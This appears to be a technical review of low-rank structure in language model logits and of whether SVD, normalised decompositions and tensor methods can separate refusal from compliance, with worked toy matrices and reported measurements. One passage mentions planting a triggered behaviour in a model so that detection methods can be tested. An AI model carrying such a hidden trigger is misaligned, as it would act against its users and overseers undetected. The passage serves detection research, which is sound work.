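# Low-rank structure in language model behaviour and the detection of distinct response modes

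## Prompt-by-output matrices, rank and response modes

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a given prompt. This conditional distribution, p(continuation | prompt), can be written as a prompt-by-output matrix, with a row for each prompt and a column for each possible output. Researchers have found that a small number of patterns, added together, often approximate these matrices closely. Whether the patterns correspond to distinct kinds of behaviour is a separate question, and refusal is an obvious test case. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, yet a model may refuse one request and comply with a very similar one, or do both when given the same request repeatedly. A method for finding the main patterns in a model's outputs might distinguish refusals from compliant answers.

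### A small matrix

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) use the tokeniser of Pythia, a small open model, and give its vocabulary as around 50,000 tokens. A model produces one token at a time, so the probability of a long continuation is the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of its second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁷ continuations, so researchers don't fill in the whole table but study the part of it given by the prompts and outputs they choose.

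A small example matrix has four invented prompts as rows and four possible first tokens of the reply as columns. In two of the prompts, the user asks how to sharpen a knife, once in a chatty tone and once formally. In the other two, the user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, in the same two tones. The entries are logits, the token scores that a model converts into probabilities.

| | Sure | Here | Sorry | Unfortunately |
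|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife, chatty | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Knife, formal | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| Poison, chatty | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| Poison, formal | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the row's total. For the chatty knife prompt, this gives "Sure" a probability of 86.5%, "Here" 11.7%, "Sorry" 1.6% and "Unfortunately" 0.2%. Adding the same number to every logit in a row leaves these probabilities unchanged, so researchers often subtract the row's mean to get centred logits. The rows above already average zero.

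The table has sixteen numbers, but adding two patterns together reproduces all of them. The first pattern adds 2 to the helpful openings and subtracts 2 from the apologies when the prompt is about knives, and does the reverse when it is about poison. The second adds 1 to the chatty tokens ("Sure", "Sorry") and subtracts 1 from the formal ones when the prompt is chatty, and does the reverse when it is formal. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such patterns that add up to it exactly, so this table has rank two.

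Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds such patterns in any matrix by writing it as a sum of components. Each component has a pattern over rows, a pattern over columns and a strength called the singular value. The row patterns have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the column patterns. In the example, the singular values are 8 for helpfulness and 4 for tone. Their squares, 64 and 16, add up to 80, which is also the sum of the table's squared entries, so helpfulness accounts for 80% of that sum. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts each column's mean before doing the same calculation, so it describes how prompts differ from the average prompt. The columns in the example also average zero, so the two methods agree here, but they may differ on real logits.

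Truncation means keeping only the strongest components. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) cites the standard result that truncating an exact SVD to r components gives the closest possible matrix of rank r, measured by total squared error. If we keep only the helpfulness component, the chatty knife row becomes 2, 2, −2, −2. The model would then open with "Sure" or "Here" equally often, at 49.1% each. The difference in tone is gone, but the chance of an apology is unchanged at 1.8%.

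KL divergence measures how much the approximate probabilities differ from the original ones. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the original probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the original and approximate probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are equal and about 0.33 here. Golowich and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence between two softmax rows is at most half the squared distance between their logits, so a close fit in logits guarantees a close fit in probabilities. The approximate rank of a matrix is the number of components needed to bring the error below a stated level, and it is hard to interpret without knowing that level and the error measure.

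If tone instead has strength 2 and helpfulness has strength 1, the rank is still two and the singular values are still 8 and 4. But a one-component truncation now keeps tone and discards helpfulness, so every prompt, poison included, has a 50% chance of an apology. A singular value measures how much of the squared logits a component accounts for, so a distinction that people care about a great deal can be in a weak component.

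The rank also depends on whether the matrix holds logits or probabilities. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) gives a short proof that log-probabilities have a rank at most one higher than the logits, because taking the log of the softmax only shifts each row of logits by a constant. In the example, the rank rises from two to three. The probabilities have the full rank of four, and their singular values of 1, 0.96, 0.76 and 0.73 are so similar that the matrix hardly compresses at all. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) also reports significantly more structure in modern models' logits than in their raw probabilities. Chen and Murfet point out that truncating a table of probabilities can leave negative entries. Keeping three of the four components here gives "Unfortunately" a probability of −0.18 after the chatty knife prompt.

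### The softmax bottleneck

In nearly every language model, the table of next-token logits, with a row for each prompt and a column for each token, has a maximum rank that doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) formalised the reason in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. The model converts each prompt into a hidden state, a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden dimension. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector of d numbers, and its logit is the dot product of the two vectors. If the hidden states are the rows of a matrix H and the token vectors are the rows of a matrix W, the whole table is H·Wᵀ, and its rank cannot exceed d however many prompts are added. For the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, d is 2,560, a small fraction of the vocabulary size.

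Yang and colleagues suspected that natural language needs a far higher rank, possibly as high as the size of the vocabulary, and that the rank limit therefore reduces models' accuracy. They argued that a few hundred basic meanings, mixed in different proportions, could hardly cover everything people say. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) took roughly 84,000 strings from Pythia's training data, counted which tokens followed each, and fitted a logit table of rank 2,560 to those counts with no other constraint. The table fit the counts much more closely than even the largest trained models did. On that sample, at least, the rank limit does not explain the models' worse fit. The sample is small compared with the 300 billion or so predictions a Pythia model makes in training, and Izzo leaves open whether the result would hold for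 a larger one. The close fit may also be partly due to strings with one dominant next token. *Lost in Backpropagation* shows that two dimensions are enough to make any one token the most likely and to set its probability as precisely as one likes.

The bottleneck limits rank for a single next token but gives no useful limit for longer continuations, as Golowich and colleagues show with an extreme case. Suppose the next-token logits after any text are a multiple of one fixed pattern, and the multiplier can be any number for each text. The table of next-token logits then has rank one. Now take a hundred prompts as rows and a hundred partial continuations as columns, and look at the next-token logits after each prompt joined to each continuation (the arrangement behind the extended logit matrix). Each joined text has its own multiplier, so the hundred-by-hundred table of multipliers is arbitrary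 and can have rank 100. If the longer tables of real models have low rank, that is a result of what the models learned and has to be measured. The longer tables are the relevant ones for refusal, because a reply that opens with "I" can still become either a refusal or an answer.

### Three meanings of "mode"

Papers in this area use the word "mode" for three different things. Chen and Murfet use it for a component. They apply SVD to the conditional distribution of text and describe the resulting "modes of variation" as patterns in the data (data modes). In work on behaviour, a mode is a recognisable kind of response, such as refusing, complying, or complying with an objection. Larsen (2025) uses categories of this kind in *The Instability of Safety*, where a judge model sorts replies into refusals, partial answers with caveats, and full compliance. Statisticians call any peak of a distribution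 a mode, and Chang and McCallum (2022) use the word this way in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*. In their example, a jester debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first and then decides on one of them. The distribution for the next word should peak at both "woman" and "king". But in the vector space of GPT-2 (2019), "king" plus "woman" is about the same as "queen" plus "man", so a hidden state that scores the first pair highly tends to raise the scores of the second pair too.

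Only the second of these is a response mode, and neither components nor peaks reliably correspond to response modes. In the toy matrix, the tone component applies to both refusals and compliant responses. "Sure" and "Here" could form two peaks after a single prompt, although both begin the same kind of response. A model that words its refusals in a hundred ways may refuse nearly every time without giving any single refusal a high enough probability to form a visible peak. Identifying response modes from components or peaks therefore requires a person or a judge model to read the text.

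### Splits between prompts and within one prompt

A between-prompt split exists when a model refuses some of a set of similar prompts and answers the others. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a wasps' nest?" share most of their words, and a model might mistakenly refuse one of them and answer the other. A within-prompt split exists when a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same prompt. This split is visible only under repeated sampling, in which a program draws each token at random according to its probability. The program usually first divides the logits by a number called the temperature. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, and a temperature of zero denotes greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

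An overall refusal rate doesn't show whether a model consistently refuses certain prompts or varies its response to the same prompt. Suppose one model always refuses five of ten prompts and always answers the other five, while another refuses each of the ten half the time. Both refuse 50% of requests, and in both the variance of the outcome (1 for a refusal, 0 for an answer) is 0.25. That variance is entirely between prompts in the first model and entirely within prompts in the second.

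A decomposition across prompts relies on differences between rows. If every prompt has the same 50% chance of refusal and the rows are otherwise alike, PCA subtracts the average row and leaves nothing to analyse, even though the model is evenly split between refusing and answering. Each row's probabilities still contain the split, but seeing it requires already knowing which outputs count as refusals. When the split is between prompts, one reply per prompt may be enough if the model is consistent, but it is hard to choose prompts so similar that topic or wording cannot explain the difference. Detecting a split within a single prompt can take many samples. If the model answers a prompt 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, five samples will all be refusals 77% of the time.

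Within-prompt splits are common enough to matter, at least in small models. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, sampling each request five times at each of four temperatures. At temperature 1.0, the label changed between samples for 12.6% of prompts with Gemma 3 12B and 23.6% with Llama 3.1 8B, with the other two models in between. One request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers across its twenty samples. The percentages overstate how often models switch between refusing and fully complying, because a change from a refusal to a partial answer also counts. They also include noise. At temperature zero, where replies should hardly vary, labels still changed for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent judging.

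*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) instead takes the prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding and measures the share that get at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. This share cannot fall as more samples are drawn, so figures based on five samples and on ten are not comparable.

Detectors for either split usually produce a score, and the standard measure of their performance is the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Larsen trained a linear classifier on surface features of prompts, such as word length and the number of sensitive terms, to predict whether the replies would be unstable, and it reached an AUC of 0.73. A linear probe is the same kind of classifier, but its inputs are the model's internal activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds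 up the results. A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If one prompt in a thousand triggers the behaviour, a detector that catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise more than fifty false alarms for every case it catches.

### Kinds of evidence

The mathematical results are the firmest, but they hold under the narrowest conditions. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* defines a model of logit rank d as one in which every choice of prompts and partial continuations yields a matrix of rank at most d. Trained models meet this condition only approximately, and measured logits show how closely. Logits alone do not identify which responses are refusals. That requires labelled responses, which introduce the labeller's errors. Larsen's two judge models agreed on 89.1% of the replies that both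 labelled, and the share of prompts with changing labels for Llama 3.1 8B was 32% according to one judge and 27.3% according to the other.

Other researchers study the model's internals. Some measure susceptibility, which is how parts of the model respond to a slight change in the training data distribution. Others look in the activations for a refusal direction, along which refused and answered prompts differ. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model acts on it. There is also no complete list of an ordinary model's response modes to check a method against. To get around this, researchers plant a behaviour by training a model to act differently on a trigger they choose, then test whether a method finds it. They know the right answer in this case, but a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one the model learned in ordinary training.

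## Mathematical limits on separating refusal from compliance

### Two prompts and two outcomes

The smallest prompt-by-output matrix that can represent both refusal and compliance has two prompts as rows and two outcomes, comply and refuse, as columns. If a model complies with the first prompt with probability p and with the second with probability 1 − p, the rows are (p, 1 − p) and (1 − p, p). This case is easy because someone has already sorted the possible replies into the two outcomes.

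The SVD of this table has two components. The first gives equal weight to both prompts and to both outcomes. It describes the average row, and its singular value is 1 for every p. The second gives opposite signs to the two prompts and to the two outcomes. Its singular value is |2p − 1|, which is 0.8 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 0.5, where both rows are (0.5, 0.5).

| p | Second singular value (probabilities) | Singular value (centred logits) | Variance within prompts |
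|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.60 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

The model refuses half the time across the two prompts, so the total variance of the outcome is 0.25 for every p. The variance between prompts is a quarter of the squared second singular value. At p = 0.9 this is 0.16, and the remaining 0.09 is variance within prompts. The second component is therefore strongest when the model's response to each prompt is fixed, and it vanishes when the model is equally likely to refuse or comply on both prompts.

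In centred logits the same table has rank one. At p = 0.9 the first row is (1.10, −1.10) and the second is (−1.10, 1.10), which is the first row times −1. The single component has a singular value of log(p / (1 − p)), or about 2.20. Compliance and refusal are opposite ends of this component, so the number of components does not give the number of response modes. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* describes the general pattern, in which every row for a model of low logit rank is a weighted sum of the rows for a few basis prompts. The weights can be negative, as they are here.

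A model that treats both prompts alike can also produce a singular value of 2.20. If it refuses both 90% of the time, both rows are (−1.10, 1.10) and the rank is again one. Only the row pattern differs, since both prompts now have the same sign. Subtracting the average row, as PCA does, distinguishes the two cases because it reduces the second table to zero and leaves the first unchanged.

### Identical rows and first response tokens

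If a model refuses every prompt 70% of the time, every row is (0.3, 0.7). PCA subtracts the average row, which leaves only zeros, as it does for any table of identical rows. Another model might always refuse seven prompts out of ten and always answer the other three. Its average row is also (0.3, 0.7), but subtracting that row leaves a component with a singular value of about 2.05. If a decomposition across prompts finds no refusal component, the model may never refuse, always refuse, or refuse every prompt at the same rate in between.

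The split between refusal and compliance becomes visible when the rows include the first tokens of the reply. Golowich and colleagues define the rows of the extended logit matrix as arbitrary token sequences, so a prompt followed by "Sure" and the same prompt followed by "I cannot" can be separate rows. Suppose the model opens 30% of its replies with "Sure" and 70% with "I cannot". It complies 93% of the time after "Sure" and refuses 97% of the time after "I cannot". The overall refusal rate is still 70%, but the single row of compliance and refusal probabilities, (0.3, 0.7), becomes two rows, (0.93, 0.07) and (0.03, 0.97). Subtracting their average leaves one component with a singular value of 0.9. For two rows and two outcomes, this value is always the difference between the two compliance probabilities.

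The method depends on the choice of openings. If the model begins both refusals and answers with "I", a row for the prompt followed by "I" is still a mixture of the two. The rows also don't show how often the model produces each opening. If a researcher places "Sure" after a prompt that the model would answer that way once in a million samples, the two rows could still be (0.93, 0.07) and (0.03, 0.97), and the component would describe how the model continues from an opening it almost never produces. One remedy is to subtract the average row, weighted by how often each opening occurs, and then multiply each row by the square root of its opening's probability. The singular value is then 0.58 for a model that opens with "Sure" 30% of the time and about 0.001 for one that does so once in a million samples.

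### Rare refusals

Refusals that affect few prompts contribute little to the squared entries of the table, even if the model always refuses those prompts. Suppose the model always answers 9,999 of 10,000 prompts and always refuses the other one. The singular values are about 99.995 and 1, so keeping only the first component loses just 0.01% of the squared norm. But it also changes the refused prompt's row to (0, 0), which is not a probability distribution.

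Subtracting the average row removes most of the large first component, but other differences between prompts can still produce larger components than the refusal. Suppose the model opens its answers with either "Sure" or "Here", and the probability of "Sure" is 51% on half the prompts and 49% on the rest. This difference is hardly noticeable on any one prompt, but over 10,000 prompts its squared deviations from the average row add up to about 2.0, compared with about 1.5 for the single refusal. PCA therefore ranks the choice of opening word above the refusal.

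Golowich and colleagues found the tables they measured to be approximately low-rank, but a low-rank approximation with small total squared error can still miss a rare refusal entirely. If only one of 10,000 prompts is refused, a table built from a random sample of 1,000 of them will omit it 90% of the time.

If the prompt is in the table, the row pattern can also be used to find it. In the two-outcome example, the second component's row pattern is zero for every prompt except the refused one. A search for components concentrated on a few rows would find this component when a search for strong components would not. It would also find every prompt whose answer is unusual in some other way.

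### Normalisation

A different scaling of the table reverses the penalty on rare refusals. Huang, Makur and colleagues (2019), in *On Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference*, study the joint distribution of two variables, which here are the prompt x and the output y. They divide each joint probability by the square root of the product of the two separate probabilities, and call the SVD of the result a modal decomposition. (Their "modes" are components.) They prove that the largest singular value is always 1 and that its patterns are the square roots of the prompt and output frequencies. Since this component contains nothing about how outputs depend on prompts, they remove it, which leaves a table with the entries

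(P(x, y) − P(x)·P(y)) / √(P(x)·P(y)).

Every entry is zero if and only if the output does not depend on the prompt. So there is nothing to decompose for a model that refuses every prompt 70% of the time.

The remaining singular values lie between 0 and 1. The largest is the highest possible correlation between a score given to each prompt and a score given to each output. In the worked example, if both prompts are equally common, the normalised table before the subtraction equals the table of probabilities. Scoring the two prompts as 1 and −1, and the two outcomes likewise, gives the correlation of 0.8 at p = 0.9.

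For the one refusal among 10,000 prompts, the joint probability of that prompt and a refusal is 1/10,000, as are the probability of the prompt and the overall probability of a refusal. The normalised entry is therefore 1, and so is the singular value of the refusal component, which is the highest possible. The 51-to-49 preference between "Sure" and "Here" has a singular value of only 0.02.

However, any output that occurs with only one prompt, and always with that prompt, gets the same singular value of 1. If a hundred prompts each have a unique reply, they produce a hundred such values, and the refusal does not stand out. Sampling noise has the same effect. With a single sampled reply per prompt, all the nonzero singular values equal 1, so a chance refusal from a model that refuses 1% of the time gets the same value as a refusal that happens every time. Huang and colleagues note that comparatively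 little data is typically enough to recover the dominant components, but this does not help with an output that occurs once in the sample.

The frequency of each prompt also affects the result. If the first prompt in the worked example is nine times as common as the second, the correlation at p = 0.9 falls from 0.8 to 0.62. Researchers would therefore find components of different strengths in the same model depending on whether they filled a test set with harmful requests or sampled ordinary conversations.

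Huang and colleagues also prove that ratios of probabilities and their logarithms give nearly the same patterns when the outputs depend only weakly on the prompts. In the worked example, the two diverge as this dependence grows stronger. Halving the logit singular value puts it on the same scale as the normalised probability value, because each prompt and each outcome has a frequency of one half. At p = 0.6 the halved logit value is 0.203 and the normalised probability value is 0.2. At p = 0.9 they are 1.10 and 0.8, and at p = 0.999 they are 3.45 and 0.998. Logits keep growing as p approaches 1, even when the model's behaviour hardly changes. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 alters fewer than one reply in a hundred but raises the logit singular value by half.

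### Why two-way tables do not identify a mixture

A researcher may suspect that a set of prompts contains two groups, one that the model mostly answers and one that it mostly refuses, without knowing which prompts belong to which. The outputs are then a mixture of two distributions. Suppose half the prompts behave like the first prompt in the worked example at p = 0.9, and half like the second. A program samples two replies to each prompt, and a judge labels them. The shares of prompts with each pair of labels are:

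| | Second reply complies | Second reply refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First reply complies | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| First reply refuses | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The table has rank two, the correct number of groups. But its components are an average of the two outcomes and a contrast between them, not the groups' distributions. Those distributions, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), are the average plus and minus a multiple of the contrast, and the table does not determine that multiple. If a table is the product A·B, it is also the product of A·R and R⁻¹·B for any invertible matrix R. This freedom to rotate and stretch the factors is called rotation ambiguity. SVD gives one answer by requiring perpendicular patterns, but the distributions of real groups need not be perpendicular. Even SVD's answer is not unique when two singular values are equal. Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012) point out in *Tensor Decompositions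 for Learning Latent Variable Models* that any two perpendicular vectors in the same plane then work equally well.

The same four shares arise if the model complies 99.0% of the time with 40% of the prompts and 17.3% of the time with the other 60%. An evaluator who collects only two replies per prompt cannot distinguish this mixture from the original one, however many prompts they use.

Requiring all the factors to be non-negative, as probabilities must be, limits the share of prompts in the mostly answered group to between 39% and 61% in this example, but every value in that range still fits. Preferring factors with many zeros, known as sparsity, leads to one of the two ends of the range. At one end, the model always complies with 39% of the prompts and complies 18% of the time with the rest. At the other, it always refuses 39% and complies 82% of the time with the rest. Both answers are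 wrong here because neither true group has a refusal or compliance rate of zero. Sparsity helps when an output occurs in only one group. *Spectral Sequence Motif Discovery* (Colombo and Vlassis, 2014), a paper on finding recurring patterns in DNA, mentions a milder version of this idea, an "anchor observation" that occurs much more often in one hidden state than in the others.

A third reply to each prompt distinguishes the two mixtures, because all three replies comply for 36.5% of prompts in the original and 39.1% in the alternative. Anandkumar and colleagues call such observations of the same hidden group "views". They prove that three views identify the groups if the views are independent once the group is known, every group has a positive share, and no group's distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. *Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (2020) presents this as a general method of estimating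 the averages of products of two and of three observations, then decomposing the resulting table and three-way array (a tensor) into the parts of the mixture.

A formula that Colombo and Vlassis use makes the calculation short enough to follow by hand. It uses a table of the first two replies to prompts whose third reply complies, recorded as shares of all prompts, with rows (0.365, 0.045) and (0.045, 0.045). Multiplying this table by the inverse of the original pair table gives a matrix with rows (0.91, −0.09) and (0.09, 0.09). The eigenvectors of a matrix are the vectors that it only rescales, and the eigenvalues are the scaling factors. When scaled so that their entries add up to one, the eigenvectors here are the two groups' distributions, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.1, are the groups' chances of compliance in the third reply.

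Anandkumar and colleagues reach the same answer by a different method. They use the pair table to transform the data so that the groups' patterns become perpendicular, then start from a random vector and repeatedly multiply it into the three-way array. If two patterns have equal strength, multiplying by an ordinary matrix would leave any combination of them pointing in the same direction. Multiplying by the three-way array instead squares the weight on each pattern at every step. Weights that start in a ratio of 4 to 3 reach about 100 to 1 after four steps, so the vector soon settles on one pattern. They then subtract that pattern and search for the next.

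With real data, the shares are only estimates. Colombo and Vlassis warn that the stability of their method depends strongly on how far apart the eigenvalues are, so groups with similar refusal rates are hard to separate. Anandkumar and colleagues bound the error of their own method if the noise in the array is small enough, but the method's initial transformation can amplify that noise. Rare groups are also difficult because a group of one prompt in 10,000 adds only a single observation to the three-way array.

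The condition on weighted sums excludes an important case, a third group of prompts that the model refuses half the time. Its distribution, (0.5, 0.5), is the average of the other two, so the theorem does not apply to single labelled replies. Anandkumar and colleagues note that combining several observations into one often restores the condition. Pairing replies gives four possible outcomes: both comply, comply then refuse, refuse then comply, and both refuse. Their probabilities are (0.81, 0.09, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.09, 0.09, 0.81) in the first two groups and 0.25 each in the third. None of these distributions is a weighted sum of the other two, and six replies per prompt provide the three views, with two replies in each. Colombo and Vlassis likewise combined neighbouring DNA letters, because their method cannot recover more groups than there are letters in the alphabet.

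Detecting response modes within one prompt requires different views. Each new sample may come from a different mode, so three separate replies may not show the same one. The views have to be three parts of a single reply, such as its opening, middle and end. Separate replies to a prompt are independent because the program draws them separately, although prompts in the same group will rarely have exactly the same refusal rate. Independence is harder to justify for parts of one reply, because they share a topic, tone and vocabulary as well as a decision to refuse or comply. The recovered groups may reflect any of these.

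A mixture must also be calculated from probabilities, because averaging logits does not give the average behaviour. If a model complies 99% of the time in one group and 30% in another of equal size, its overall compliance rate is 64.5%. Averaging the logits for the two groups and converting the result back to a probability gives 86.7%. The basis rows of a low-rank logit table are therefore not the components of a mixture, even when every other condition holds.

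### Next words with more than one peak

Chang and McCallum proved that a standard output layer cannot produce certain splits between outcomes at a single token, although the examples so far have assumed that a model can produce any split. In their jester sentence, the next word should be either "king" or "woman". If the token vectors satisfy king + woman = queen + man exactly, the logits of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man", whatever the hidden state. The two intended words therefore cannot both have higher logits than the other two. It also follows that P(king)·P(woman) = P(queen)·P(man). If "king" and "woman" are equally likely, the combined probability of "queen" and "man" must be at least as high as theirs, so the intended words can have at most half the total probability.

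The first theorem generalises this to any set of tokens whose vectors are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them equals zero even though the weights are not all zero. Every such set contains a subset of tokens that cannot all have positive logits higher than those of the set's other tokens. The theorem assumes a single hidden state and no bias term (a fixed amount added to each token's logit). It also assumes that the vectors are nonzero and lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, so that some hidden state would give them all positive logits. The restriction to positive logits matters when the weights do not add up to zero, because negative logits can then reverse the comparison. Chang and McCallum believe that a model's highest-ranked tokens rarely have negative logits in practice.

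Real token vectors are only approximately dependent, so a second theorem allows a small error in the relation and limits the length of the hidden state. For example, if the error has length 0.01 and the hidden state is no longer than 20, "king" and "woman" cannot both have logits of at least 0.3 while "queen" and "man" stay below 0.2. If "king" and "woman" are equally likely, and so are "queen" and "man", then "king" can be at most about 11% more likely than "queen". A larger error makes the limit looser. In the GPT-2 probabilities that Chang and McCallum show for the jester sentence, "king" has 0.70, "queen" 0.15, "woman" 0.05 and "man" 0.02. The product for "king" and "woman" is about twelve times that for "queen" and "man", so these four vectors are some way from the exact relation.

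Chang and McCallum tested whether a model could learn such splits by fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on about 122,000 examples, built from templates that mention two words and can plausibly end with either. They kept the token vectors fixed and tested on word pairs that did not appear in training. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct word a higher probability. For pairs at opposite corners of the parallelogram, such as "king" and "woman", validation perplexity was 2.30 with the standard output layer and 1.75 with a mixture of softmaxes, an output layer that averages several distributions, each computed from its own vector. For pairs at neighbouring corners, such as "king" and "queen", the gap was smaller (2.11 against 1.87). After a sentence about having visited Paris and Germany and loving one of them more, the standard model gave "Paris" 89.3% and "Germany"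 3.3%, less than the 4.5% it gave "France", which the sentence does not mention. Chang and McCallum's multi-vector layer gave "Paris" 54.4% and "Germany" 38.9%.

The effect on ordinary text was much smaller. On web text, their layer reduced GPT-2 Small's perplexity from 18.72 to 18.29. The improvement was about three times as large in the 10% of contexts where the layer predicted several separate peaks as in the rest, which supports their explanation. The problem may persist in larger models. Chang and McCallum compared token vectors in models from GPT-2 Small to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and found that the vectors of related words did not consistently become more independent with size, but they left open whether the problem is less severe in larger models. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) attributes the limit to token vectors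 that stay the same in every context. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) still says that language models define next-token probabilities with the same kind of output layer.

The theorems do not rule out a model splitting its probability between refusing and complying. The embeddings of 50,000 tokens in a space of a few thousand dimensions must include linearly dependent sets, but "Sure" and "Sorry" are affected only if their embeddings have the linear relation to other tokens' embeddings that the theorems require. Chang and McCallum tested places, family words and other nouns, not the openings of refusals. The limit also applies to one token at a time, so a model can give nearly all its probability to "I" and then divide it between "can" and "cannot" at the next token.

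## Measurements of output logits across prompts and continuations

Golowich and colleagues measured how closely a few components can reproduce the logits of real models. They released the study in October 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026.

### The extended logit matrix

The extended logit matrix has one row for each prompt, called a history. Its columns are grouped into blocks, one for each partial continuation, called a future. Each block has one column for every token in the vocabulary. To fill in the block for a history and a future, a program joins the two texts, runs the model on the result and records the centred logits for the next token. If the history is "The capital of France" and the future is "is the city of", the block holds the next-token logits after "The capital of France is the city of".

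If the futures included every text up to some length, a single row would contain everything needed to sample a continuation of that length. A program could read the logits for the empty future, sample a token, move to the block for that token and repeat. Any tendency to refuse would therefore have to be somewhere in the row, though it may be absent from the strong components.

Golowich and colleagues filled in only part of this table. They drew 200-character passages from a text collection and took either a history or a future from each, up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. Histories were 50 to 200 characters long and futures at most 150. A history and a future never come from the same passage, so the joined texts rarely make sense. For example, a fragment about an airstrip in Nigeria might be followed by the end of a sentence about a vicar.

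With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the full table for 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures would have 10¹³ entries. Golowich and colleagues reduced it to 5 billion by keeping only 50 tokens for each future, the ones most probable under the model after that future alone. This is a reasonable choice for studying text in general, but the table could be missing a token like "Sorry", which may be likely only because of the request before it. They also removed about 60 empty futures, so the table doesn't cover the first token after a history, where many refusals begin.

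The models were two OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Llama and Gemma with about 1 billion each, and Mamba with 1.4 billion. Mamba is a state space model, which processes text through a running summary instead of attention, which the others use. The texts came from Wikipedia, scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and general web pages.

### How fast the singular values shrink

If the 10,000 by 500,000 table held independent draws from a standard normal distribution, nearly all its singular values would lie between about 607 and 807, so no component would be much stronger than the others. Golowich and colleagues found that the singular values of trained models' tables approximately follow a power law, in which the i-th value is proportional to i^(−α). A larger α means a faster decline. The fit leaves out the largest singular value and counts from the second largest. For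 OLMo-7b, α is 0.536, so the thousandth value in the fit is about one fortieth of the first.

| Model | Text | Histories and futures | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | Wikipedia | 10,000 | 0.536 |
| OLMo-1b | Wikipedia | 10,000 | 0.561 |
| Mamba-1.4b | Wikipedia | 10,000 | 0.563 |
| Gemma-1b | Wikipedia | 10,000 | 0.565 |
| Llama-1b | Wikipedia | 10,000 | 0.573 |
| OLMo-1b, untrained | Wikipedia | 10,000 | 0.374 |
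| OLMo-1b | Web pages | 4,000 | 0.539 |
| OLMo-1b | Code | 4,000 | 0.589 |
| OLMo-1b | Mathematics | 4,000 | 0.590 |
| OLMo-1b | Scientific papers | 4,000 | 0.598 |

All the trained models have exponents above 1/2, and the untrained one falls below it. This threshold matters because the error of a truncated table depends on the squares of the discarded singular values, which are proportional to i^(−2α). If α is above 1/2, the sum of the squares stays bounded as the table grows, so a fixed number of components can keep the relative error below any chosen level. If α is below 1/2, the sum grows without limit, and any fixed number of components accounts for a shrinking share of it. At the untrained model's exponent of 0.374, half of the squared norm lies in the first sixteenth of the components, which is about 640 components for a table with 10,000 rows and 64,000 for one with a million.

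Golowich and colleagues are most interested in the table of all plausible histories and futures, which is far too large to compute. They compared each table they did compute with parts of it containing between a sixteenth and a half of its entries. They found nearly the same power law and expect it to hold for much larger tables.

But the exponents are so close to 1/2 that "low rank" can still mean a very large number of components. The squared norm left over after r components is proportional to r^(1−2α), or r^(−0.072) when α is 0.536. Halving this remainder takes about 15,000 times as many components. If the power law held exactly, the first 100 components would account for 62% of the squared norm in a table with 10,000 rows, but only 31% in an infinitely large one. Reaching 90% in the infinite table would take roughly 40 trillion components.

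These percentages exclude the largest singular value, which may account for much of the squared norm in the real tables. A truncated table could therefore look accurate overall while missing most of what the remaining components contribute. If the largest component mainly describes what all the rows have in common, refused and answered prompts would differ in those remaining components.

The extrapolation also depends on the exponent staying above 1/2, and a decline from 0.536 to below 0.5 would reverse the conclusion about very large tables. Golowich and colleagues report that the exponent tends to fall slightly as the table grows, which they think may be because a small bump among the first few singular values matters less in a larger table. They suggest that this effect may also explain two lower exponents for OLMo-1b, 0.543 with 200 tokens per future and 0.527 with 50 random tokens. But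 those tables had only about 2,000 and 4,000 histories, compared with 10,000 for the original figure of 0.561, so their exponents should have been higher if size were the cause.

Singular values describe errors in logits, so Golowich and colleagues also measured errors in probabilities. They calculated the KL divergence between the model's next-token distribution and the one from the truncated table, counting only the 50 tokens kept for each future, and averaged it over all pairs of histories and futures. For trained models, this average fell roughly as a power law between ranks 5 and 500, and the smaller tables gave similar curves. For OLMo-7b, the truncated tables did better than a baseline that predicts from the future alone.

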